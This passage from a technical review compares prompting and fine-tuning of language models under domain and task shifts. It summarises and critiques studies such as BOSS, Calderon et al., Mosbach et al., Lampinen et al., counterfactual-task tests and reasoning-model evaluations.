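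The published comparison lists ELECTRA-large's average as 69.7, but the eight scores in the same row average 74.7, so its lead over the prompted GPT models is larger than reported. The prompted models' scores fell slightly less from in-domain to out-of-domain data. gpt-3.5-turbo lost 11.5 points, or 14.7% of its in-domain score, and ELECTRA-large lost 14.6 points, or 16.3%. Yang and colleagues advise caution because the GPT models may have been trained on the test data. That would have raised the GPT models' scores, so it can't explain why they scored lower than ELECTRA-large.

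Calderon and colleagues tested milder shifts, mostly between topics or genres within one dataset. They put four solved examples in each prompt and compared seven large models with the fine-tuned model that scored best on the source domain's development data. They limited this part of the study to three domains and 600 test examples per task because of the cost of commercial models. Each cell in the table gives the average score within a domain, then across domains.

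| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 → 91.7 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 95.2 → 94.7 |
| NLI | 91.0 → 89.0 | 72.9 → 71.7 | 87.0 → 86.0 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 74.4 → 47.2 | 52.7 → 51.9 | 51.0 → 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 → 83.5 | 60.1 → 59.7 | 71.0 → 71.1 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 → 77.5 | 74.6 → 74.5 | 76.0 → 75.8 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 63.2 → 62.0 | 64.7 → 64.4 | 64.1 → 64.0 |
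| Writing titles for reviews | 65.1 → 63.2 | 58.5 → 58.4 | 58.0 → 57.9 |

The GPT models lost less than the fine-tuned model on almost every task, but they scored higher across domains on only three of the seven: the two kinds of sentiment analysis and summarising. On sentiment about particular features, the fine-tuned model lost 27 points and GPT-4 lost 3, but their final scores were within a point of each other. GPT-4 lost less mainly because it started much lower. For question answering and writing titles, choosing the model with the smaller drop would mean choosing the one that scored lower across domains.

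Calderon and colleagues attribute the prompted models' smaller drops to weaker "anchoring" to the source domain, since a few examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights. In their table for sentiment across domains, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 93.9 and the best fine-tuned model scored 91.7, which contradicts their statement that the fine-tuned models beat every non-GPT model in both settings.

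These mixed results agree with what Awadalla and colleagues found in question answering, where the best in-context and best fine-tuned models tied on new datasets. With models of this generation, prompting was a good choice for sentiment but a poor one for extracting names or answers.

### Examples from the wrong domain

A prompted model can also depend on data from the wrong domain if the examples in its prompt come from there. In BOSS, adding examples from the training dataset raised gpt-3.5-turbo's average out-of-domain score by 1.6 points over giving none. About two thirds of the total gain came from the three named entity datasets, where examples show what counts as an entity. On tweets, examples from product reviews lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 65.3%.

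Yuan and colleagues also tried prompting with examples from each new dataset's own training data, when such data existed and fit in the prompt. With these examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 6.3 points higher on NewsQA and 3.5 points higher on AdversarialQA than it did with SQuAD examples. The datasets differ in passage length and question style, so matching examples may have made the task clearer. Some of the prompted model's deficit in question answering may therefore reflect unfamiliar conventions. But even with NewsQA examples, gpt-3.5-turbo reached only 56.6, well below the small model's 63.8. On the other tasks, examples from the new dataset made little difference, and text-davinci-003 often did slightly worse with them.

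Calderon and colleagues found that matching examples helped on most tasks, though usually by a point or less for the GPT models. More examples generally raised scores within and across domains, but sometimes widened the gap between the two.

The choice of examples within one dataset can matter more. In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B eight examples per prompt on seven classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 76.3% with random examples and 81.6% with the training texts most similar in meaning to the text being classified.

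Their own method, which reached 84.0%, first retrieves 30 training texts similar to the test text as candidate examples. A small fine-tuned RoBERTa then estimates the probability of each label for every candidate and for the test text, and the method favours candidates whose probabilities match those of the test text. When the examples came from a different dataset, it still beat two competing methods by 3.2 and 4.4 points on average. It is not much of an alternative to fine-tuning, because it needs a labelled dataset large enough to fine-tune RoBERTa and then uses the same data to supply the examples.

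### Instructions fitted to one dataset

Even a prompt without examples can be fitted too closely to one domain. Some developers write the instruction with a program that shows a language model labelled examples, asks it to propose instructions that would produce those labels, and keeps the instruction that scores best. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, optimized instructions for gpt-3.5-turbo this way on one dataset and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy on sentiment analysis, averaged over five runs.

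| Instruction optimized on | Yelp | Flipkart | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.7 | 78.4 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Flipkart | 69.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| IMDb | 71.1 | 76.9 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Amazon | 75.5 | 85.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |

Each column compares instructions on the same test set, so the differences are target drops for prompts. They average 5.5 points, and the largest is 10.6, for an instruction optimized on reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart and used on Yelp. Accuracy on Yelp also varied more across runs with instructions optimized on Flipkart, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with 0.7 for those optimized on Yelp.

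The worst failure was on DROP, the dataset of questions about quantities in Wikipedia passages. Li and colleagues separated questions with numerical answers from those whose answer is a span of text. Instructions optimized on the numerical questions scored an F1 of 20.1 on the span questions, compared with 63.1 for instructions optimized on span questions. A plausible reason is that the numerical instructions led the model to answer with numbers. On the numerical questions, instructions optimized on span questions scored 57.7, higher than the 51.9 for instructions optimized on numerical questions.

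On NLI, instructions from MultiNLI transferred to ANLI with hardly any loss, scoring 45.4% compared with 46.0% for instructions optimized on ANLI itself. For sentiment, instructions usually transferred best between datasets with similar wording and label proportions, but these similarities did not explain the results on every task.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that needs unlabelled text from the new domain. Their method generates several instructions from the labelled data, has the model label the new texts with each one, and keeps only the texts whose labels agree across enough of the instructions. It then optimizes a final instruction on the labelled data and the kept texts together. This improved performance on the new data and roughly preserved it on the old. The experiments used a single model from 2023. GPT-6 Luna's results varied little across wordings, which suggests that the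 choice of instruction matters less for current large models, at least when people write the instructions.

### Training the small model on the large model's labels

The company can also combine the two approaches by having a large model label its tweets and then fine-tuning a small model on them. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) tests this for hate speech, where datasets differ in their communities and labelling rules as well as their wording. Training on a large model's labels substantially improved a BERT-style classifier on a new dataset, without any human labels from that dataset. The small model learns some of the large model's mistakes, but it trains on the kind of text it will classify and is much cheaper to run.

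Training on a wide range of datasets may reduce the need for new labels. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on many hate speech datasets. On datasets left out of training, the fine-tuned model generally did better than the same model with only a prompt. The comparison did not test whether it would also beat a much larger prompted model, but it shows that the losses from fine-tuning on a single dataset can be avoided.

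## In-context learning and fine-tuning compared within one model

To isolate the effect of prompting, researchers adapt the same pretrained model separately by prompting and by fine-tuning, using the same examples for both. Comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one would mix the effect of prompting with that of model size.

Both methods also have to use the same number of examples. A model fine-tuned on all of MultiNLI has far more opportunity to learn that dataset's shortcuts than a model with 16 examples in its prompt. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that an earlier study varied both model size and the number of examples by comparing GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with the much smaller RoBERTa, fine-tuned on full datasets.

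### Sixteen examples for both methods

Mosbach and colleagues used seven versions of OPT, with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They compared putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples, and repeated this with ten different samples. The out-of-domain tests used sentence pairs whose shared words mislead a model. For NLI, the examples came from MultiNLI or the smaller RTE, and the test was the word-overlap part of HANS. For paraphrase detection, the examples came from QQP and the test was PAWS.

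Their fine-tuning closely resembled prompting. They kept the model's own output layer instead of adding a new one, and adjusted the weights to make "Yes" or "No" the more probable continuation of each sentence pair. With both methods, the model's answer was whichever of the two words was more probable.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the fine-tuned model scored on HANS than the prompted model of the same size, averaged over the ten samples.

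| Size of OPT | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly ahead of in-context learning at two model sizes and never far behind. With Pythia, another family of open models, it led by 2 to 8 points at four of five sizes and tied at the fifth. These results contradict the idea that fine-tuning inherently generalizes worse, at least for these models.

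Results varied widely between samples, which the averages don't show. With MultiNLI examples in the prompt, only the 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS, and only for four of the ten samples. Many of the large fine-tuned models scored at least as high on HANS as on their original task, but others failed. The paraphrase results add almost nothing to the comparison, because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better on QQP itself than always giving the most common label would.

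### Choosing a checkpoint

A fine-tuned model's accuracy on new data can change sharply during training, so the result depends on which saved version, or checkpoint, researchers test. Mosbach and colleagues compared choosing the checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy, the last checkpoint, and the one with the best accuracy on HANS.

Only the largest models did well on HANS when checkpoints were selected by in-domain accuracy, but smaller models also did well when the selection was by HANS accuracy. For example, seven of the ten 2.7-billion-parameter models trained on RTE then scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. The last checkpoint was often good after training on RTE but usually poor after training on MultiNLI.

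The table above uses the in-domain rule. Of these rules, only that one and taking the last checkpoint can be followed without labels from the new domain. The paper also concludes that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30 billion weights, but the table shows a tie at that size, so the advantage seems to depend on using HANS to choose checkpoints.

A few labels may be enough to choose a checkpoint. For OPT with 13 billion weights, accuracy on 50 random items from the new test set correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set over the course of training. But checkpoints differ enormously on HANS, which makes them easier to tell apart. Fifty labelled tweets give a margin of error of about 11 points at 80% accuracy, too wide to separate checkpoints that differ by two or three points.

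### Learning new facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a much larger difference between the methods, in favour of in-context learning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts and asked questions whose answers followed from them. For in-context learning, they put the whole set of facts in the prompt. The largest sets contained repetition, so for those they used a random eighth.

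One dataset describes fictional celebrities in 3,600 training examples. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description and asks the model to choose the right name from four options. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names that had come after a description in the training data, and the correct names had only come before one.

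The other datasets use nonsense words, so that the model cannot know the answers from pretraining:

- A set of 100 comparisons has sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asks how glon compare with femp. Prompting was better, but by less than on the celebrities.
- A set of 69 short arguments has premises like "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model has to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning beat guessing, and prompting did much better.
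- A set of 2,200 short articles describes 110 categories of animals and objects, their properties and how they are related. Prompting was moderately better overall. It hardly helped with categories for which the articles gave only one fact, the larger group they belong to.

Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts from the articles, but not on those about the celebrities. Other facts may have supported the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also use the wings to infer that eagles are birds.

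Lampinen and colleagues used the model's in-context learning to improve its fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence and to infer what follows from each document combined with all the others, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on this larger set generalized about as well as the model given the facts in its prompt on the celebrity dataset, and often better on the other datasets. This method takes more computation during training, but the model no longer needs the facts in its prompt.

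The advantage of prompting depends on the model and the material. On some questions, such as those that required combining two facts, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much worse at using its prompt.

These experiments test whether a model can use new information flexibly. The text domain doesn't change, since the questions are about the same invented things and use much the same language. The company has a different problem, because its model can already distinguish praise from criticism but has to do so in unfamiliar text. The near-zero score on reversed facts therefore doesn't show how well a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews will do on tweets.

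### Invented languages

Contamination could also bias a comparison within one model by helping one method more than the other. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by teaching models artificial languages, each a set of strings generated by a probabilistic grammar. Pretraining data are very unlikely to contain the test strings, and a program can check whether any string is valid.

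One of the grammars builds strings of digits from small blocks. One block, for instance, is either "31" or "123", and other rules determine how blocks combine. Ghosh and colleagues gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights up to 1,024 valid strings, with no instructions. They either fine-tuned the models on the strings or put as many strings as would fit in the prompt. For each method, they used the best training length or number of repetitions.

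They then tested whether a model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. Comparing the probabilities of valid strings alone would be unfair because the two methods use different prompts and weights, which both affect a string's probability.

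In domain, fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning. Every model fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512, had an AUC above 0.99. With in-context learning on up to 32 strings, the average AUC of each model family ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3) to 0.78 (Qwen). In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in only a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

For the out-of-domain test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar, for example replacing "123" with "132". In-context learning and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. Two of the five new rules, as printed, are identical to the old ones, so the most distant languages may be less distant than intended.

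It is debatable whether a model should do well on this test. Strings with "132" break a rule of the language the model has learned, so a perfect learner of the old grammar would have reason to reject them. The test resembles a change in the correct labels more than a move from reviews to tweets. The tie shows that neither method adapts to rules it has not seen, but it is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar text that still follows the old rules.

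Ghosh and colleagues also compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on MultiNLI, with examples from one genre and test items from either the same genre or a different one. Fine-tuning was better overall in both cases. They take this to suggest that domains in natural language are poorly defined, and they suspect contamination because Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models. The genres are close together for this task, as the small drops that Calderon and colleagues measured also suggest. But Qwen-2.5-7B was also the best in-context learner on the artificial language, where contamination is implausible, so it may just be a better model.

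Pretraining can still affect how well a model learns an invented language. When the strings consisted of tokens that rarely occur in pretraining data, in-context learning became much worse, while fine-tuning was hardly affected. This is a reason to use fine-tuning for text full of rare symbols or codes.

### Why the results differ

The three studies tested different abilities. In NLI, a large pretrained model can already do part of the task, so the examples mainly show it which task to do and how to answer, and sixteen can be enough with either method. Invented facts, by contrast, appear only in the examples. A prompted model has them in its context when it answers, but a fine-tuned model has to retrieve them from its weights, and a model trained on a fact stated in one direction may not be able to use it in the other.

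"Out of domain" also meant something different in each experiment. On HANS, the task stayed the same but a shortcut failed. Lampinen and colleagues kept the facts and changed the inference, while Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the language. Only the MultiNLI experiment tested an ordinary change of genre, and that change was mild.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning benefit differently from additional examples. OPT's prompt can hold 2,048 tokens, which is too few for 32 RTE examples, whereas fine-tuning has no such limit. In the experiments on artificial languages, fine-tuning's advantage over in-context learning within the same language grew with the number of strings. Mosbach and colleagues found that more training examples also improved the larger models' out-of-domain accuracy on HANS, while the smallest models improved only in domain.

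Training length may explain part of the disagreement with Awadalla and colleagues, who found prompted question-answering models more robust than their SQuAD scores predicted. Ghosh and colleagues object that the fine-tuned models in that study were trained for only two to five passes through the data. Mosbach and colleagues used 40 passes, but over only 16 examples, so the counts are not directly comparable.

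Fine-tuning looks better by comparison when the model tested is poor at in-context learning, and a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it learns in context. On the artificial language, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model learned better in context than its 12-billion-parameter one. None of these comparisons covers a current leading model. OPT dates from 2022 and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues tested only models without instruction training.

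### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning sometimes reduces accuracy on new data, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism for this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Pretraining gives a network useful features, which are the internal representations that the output layer uses to make predictions. Fine-tuning adapts these features to the training data but leaves them largely unchanged for other kinds of input. The output layer adapts to the altered features and then makes errors on inputs whose features have barely changed.

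A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose x₁ measures the praise a text expresses in standard English and x₂ the praise it expresses in slang. Pretraining has taught the network to add them up, and an output weight v turns the sum into a score:

f(x) = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with b₁ = b₂ = 1

The correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but the film reviews used for training contain no slang, so x₂ is always 0. Linear probing freezes b₁ and b₂ and trains only v. This gives v = 2, which is correct for both the reviews and slang.

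Full fine-tuning changes all three weights to reduce the squared error. How the error responds to b₂ is given by

∂(y − f(x))² / ∂b₂ = −2 · v · x₂ · (y − f(x))

This is 0 whenever x₂ is 0, so b₂ stays at 1. Training changes only b₁ and v. If v starts at 0 and training proceeds in very small steps, b₁ ends at about 1.60 and v at about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the network scores every review correctly. For slang, it gives 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. Stopping early would not help, because v is even further from 2 at every earlier point.

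Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks and tested the idea on ten shifts between image datasets. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in domain and 59% out of domain, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing. The theory also suggests linear probing before full fine-tuning as a remedy. In the example, v would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so no error would remain to distort b₁. On the image datasets, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in domain and 10 points out of domain.

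The mechanism requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features or very similar datasets, fine-tuning could beat linear probing out of domain as well.

### Does distortion explain losses in language models?

The evidence from text is mixed. In GLUE-X, probing before fine-tuning helped slightly in the one case shown. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found more support with RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets, including the BOSS sentiment sets. Probing first gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning both in and out of domain, and the features changed less. They add a second reason why the features change less, which is that probing makes the weights of the output layer much larger, so a small change in the features is enough to change the answer. The larger weights also make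 the model overconfident, which developers can correct by rescaling its outputs.

Other results fit the theory less well. Awadalla and colleagues found that freezing most of the network did not make question-answering models more robust. The assumption that features for other inputs stay fixed may also fail in a deep network. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on new facts also shifted its representations of things outside the training data and rearranged them relative to one another.

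The theory could help explain why fine-tuning did so well in the OPT experiments. Distortion arises when a network starts with an untrained output layer, but Mosbach and colleagues kept the pretrained one. When they tried a new, randomly initialized output layer on RTE, results were worse overall. This fits the theory, though a new layer is also hard to train with 16 examples.

A change in features may result from poor pretraining as well as cause poor generalization. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the random starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using groups of four cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on groups that mixed the two.

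All the models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Those that generalized better tended to change less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40). According to Yang and Park, this is because a model with good representations can learn the task without changing them, while a model with poor ones has to change them to fit the training data.

They tested this by training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, these models reached 28% and 27% accuracy on mixed groups, but accuracy stayed at about 7% when they imitated only the good model's outputs. The same approach improved generalization in two small, real language models, the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights. So preserving features should help only when pretraining has produced good ones.

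### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

Developers can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that include solved examples. A company might do this if it expects to collect labelled tweets later and wants to add them to the prompt without retraining. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the developer chooses the examples for the training prompts.

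One study trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. It tested them on general text and on specialised text, such as medical, legal and religious material. It also varied how closely the most similar example in the prompt resembled the sentence to be translated.

Models trained with random examples gradually stopped using the prompt. When a very similar example was available, their quality barely rose and was lower than that of models fine-tuned without any examples. This is a serious weakness in a new domain, where a few relevant examples could help most.

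Models trained with the most similar examples had the opposite weakness. They used close matches well but translated worse when the prompt contained none, and they sometimes copied an irrelevant answer. One model was asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, but it copied the translation of another sentence in the prompt, about how much lactose a tablet contains.

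The remedy is to mix different kinds of examples in the training prompts. Malu and colleagues filled half of the prompts with random examples, a quarter with the examples most similar to the input, and a quarter with one similar example and random others. In some prompts, they also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the sentence to translate and its correct translation. The resulting models made good use of similar examples and were competitive without them, in both general and specialised text. Results were much the same for writing database queries and for converting requests in Spanish, German and French into a formal notation. They did not test classification, so it is unclear how much the method would help with labelling tweets.

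## Tasks that were absent from training

A classifier trained on film reviews does the same task on a different kind of text when it labels tweets. A prompted model can also be given a kind of task it had no training examples for, such as sorting tweets by a scheme that a company has just invented.

### Leaving out a type of task

In 2021 and 2022, several groups fine-tuned models on many tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on types of task that were entirely absent from the fine-tuning. The best-known collections are FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions. Super-NaturalInstructions is the largest, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types.

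In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested models on types of task left out of fine-tuning. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI), and wrote ten templates per dataset to turn its items into instructions. To test NLI, they fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on other clusters, then gave it NLI instructions without solved examples, and they repeated this process for other clusters. The fine-tuned model beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training lowered performance on the held-out clusters. These scores are now of historical interest, since developers train almost every assistant model on instructions.

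The results also depend on how researchers separate one task from another. Sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other, so a model trained to detect paraphrases has already been trained on part of NLI. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded both the NLI and paraphrase clusters from training when they tested NLI. But they kept yes-or-no questions about a passage, which also require a model to determine what a text implies. It is even harder to tell which tasks are new to current models, because instruction data often include the benchmark datasets themselves.

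### Training on part of a family of tasks

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on tasks they generate. (The artificial languages that Ghosh and colleagues used were new to their models, but those models had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text.) *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used a family of tasks in which the difference between any two is easy to measure.

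Each task is a list w of ten numbers. The prompt contains up to 50 pairs of an input x, also ten numbers, and an output y:

y = w · x + ε

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ε is random noise, which is zero in the main experiment. The model is never given w, so it has to predict the output for the last input from the earlier pairs in the prompt. This is in-context learning with numbers instead of text.

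Every task vector w has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The larger the angle between two tasks, the more they differ. Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole of the sphere. They trained twelve transformers, one for each cap size from 15 degrees (only very similar tasks) to 180 degrees (the whole sphere), and tested each on tasks at every distance from the pole.

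Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks from the cap but worse on tasks outside it. Models trained on larger caps learned a general solution from an incomplete set of tasks and did about equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole.

By a simple calculation, though, a cap of 120 degrees covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle whatever the number of dimensions, so the share of tasks covered does not seem to determine where the change occurs.

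The general solution performs much like ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear relationship to data, which works for any w. The specialized models did better than least squares on tasks from their own cap when the prompt contained few examples, because they had learned the distribution of those tasks.

A learner that fit its training distribution perfectly would not generalize to the rest of the sphere, because it would treat tasks outside the cap as impossible. At best, it could answer as if the task were the nearest one inside the cap. Models trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better than this on the opposite side of the sphere, so their generalization depended on not fitting the training distribution perfectly.

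Goddard and colleagues also tested what changes the angle at which the transition occurs. It occurred at about 135 degrees both when the outputs were noisy and when the output was one of two classes. In two nonlinear versions, it occurred at about 60 and 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks. In models with two, three and ten layers, it occurred at about 120 degrees.

The number of training tasks also mattered. The researchers trained another 480 models, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new ones, even those from the same cap. Models trained on many tasks generalized only within the cap if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. If language models behave the same way, a developer might gain less from adding thousands of similar tasks than from adding a few very different ones.

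That condition is doubtful, because all the tasks in the main experiment share one form and differ only in w. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which transformers mostly failed when the form of the relationship changed, even after training on varied tasks.

### New combinations of known steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much more negative conclusion from another set of controlled experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

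The tasks combine two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The model has to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. On pairs seen in training, every output was completely correct. When the training data contained every pair except moving a letter twice, accuracy on that pair was 0.01%. The model always got the first step right but then gave a wrong answer, apparently because it followed the most similar pair from training.

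In another test, a model trained to apply the two operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. Its answers were all correct even though its intermediate steps were all wrong. Both orders produce the same final string, so the model could reach the correct answer by repeating the steps from training. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps leading to it are correct.

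Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained only on strings of four letters got no strings of three or five letters entirely right. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols lowered accuracy. But the models quickly learned a new pair when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the training data.

Some of these tests are unfair. In the most distant shift, the model trains on only one operation and is tested on the other, whose symbol it has never seen. Nothing in the training data indicates what that symbol means, so no learner could get this right. The test that leaves out a single pair is fairer, because the model has seen both operations in both positions.

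Zhao and colleagues support their view with a limit on the expected loss on the test distribution:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss on one example, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how different the two distributions are, from 0 if identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The formula allows the loss to rise with Δ but does not show that it must. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The limit is therefore uninformative for the cases that Zhao and colleagues found hardest. Goddard and colleagues' models had low error on tasks that did not overlap at all with their training tasks.

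The two studies may differ mainly in the variety of their training data. Zhao and colleagues trained on at most three combinations in the basic experiment and on a single string length, which resembles training on a narrow cap. When they packed the training text so that its effective length varied, the models handled new lengths better.

### Do toy models tell us about large ones?

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning in large ones. He also argues that the letter tasks require computation rather than reasoning. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and try another approach, whereas these tasks have one fixed sequence of steps. He adds that people also reason badly outside the fields they know.

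Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and fine-tuned two existing ones, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter tasks. On new combinations of familiar operations, the two fine-tuned models scored only 8.5% and 0.01%, respectively. But these scores come from large models fine-tuned on a few rigid patterns, so they don't show how well the same models would do if a prompt explained the operations in words, which is how most people would give them a new task.

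*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on pretraining data that included examples of special tasks at a controlled frequency. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. A small model's failure on a task it has rarely seen is therefore a poor guide to a large model's performance, though the experiment did not cover tasks that were absent from the training data.

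### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Researchers cannot be sure that a task is absent from a large model's pretraining data, because the data are too extensive and often secret. But they can change the rules of a common task so that the usual procedure gives the wrong answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where addition carries at nine instead of ten.

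The table shows some results for GPT-4 in its version of March 2023, with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual rule (%) | Accuracy, changed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Working out a program's result | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
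| Locating objects from directions | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |

GPT-4 scored close to 50% on the chess task, the score expected from guessing, so it had almost no ability left there. It beat chance on most tasks, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the usual version of each.

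Misunderstanding the new rule explains little of GPT-4's 60-point drop in accuracy on addition. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, and GPT-4 got 90% of them right.

The changed tasks may also be inherently harder, but difficulty alone does not explain the pattern across bases. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 but less common, so familiarity with a base seems to have mattered more than its similarity to base 10.

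Putting 16 solved examples in the prompt recovered much of the loss, raising GPT-4's accuracy on these sums to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues still doubted that more examples would close the gap completely, because the gains were levelling off.

### Rare tasks and reasoning models

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicts that, because language models learn by predicting internet text, they should do better on common tasks than on rare ones. They should also do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. Models from 2023 showed both effects. For example, they were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence of words.

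Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before answering, might be less affected. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, the large performance gaps seen in earlier models had mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, a much rarer task.

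Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1-preview sort words that all began with "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also had it decode messages in which every letter had moved along the alphabet by either 13 places, a shift that is common online, or 12, which is rare. Accuracy was about the same for both shifts when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but lower for the rare shift when the message was an unlikely one.

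o1-preview's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the cipher task, it ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model also used more tokens when the answer was improbable and, for ciphers and acronyms, when the task was the rare version. Extra reasoning can evidently compensate for unfamiliarity, but it takes more compute.

Better instructions can help too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that generates a strategy for a task and adds it to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the method helped more with uncommon shifts than common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. It also improved the performance of weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low reasoning effort.

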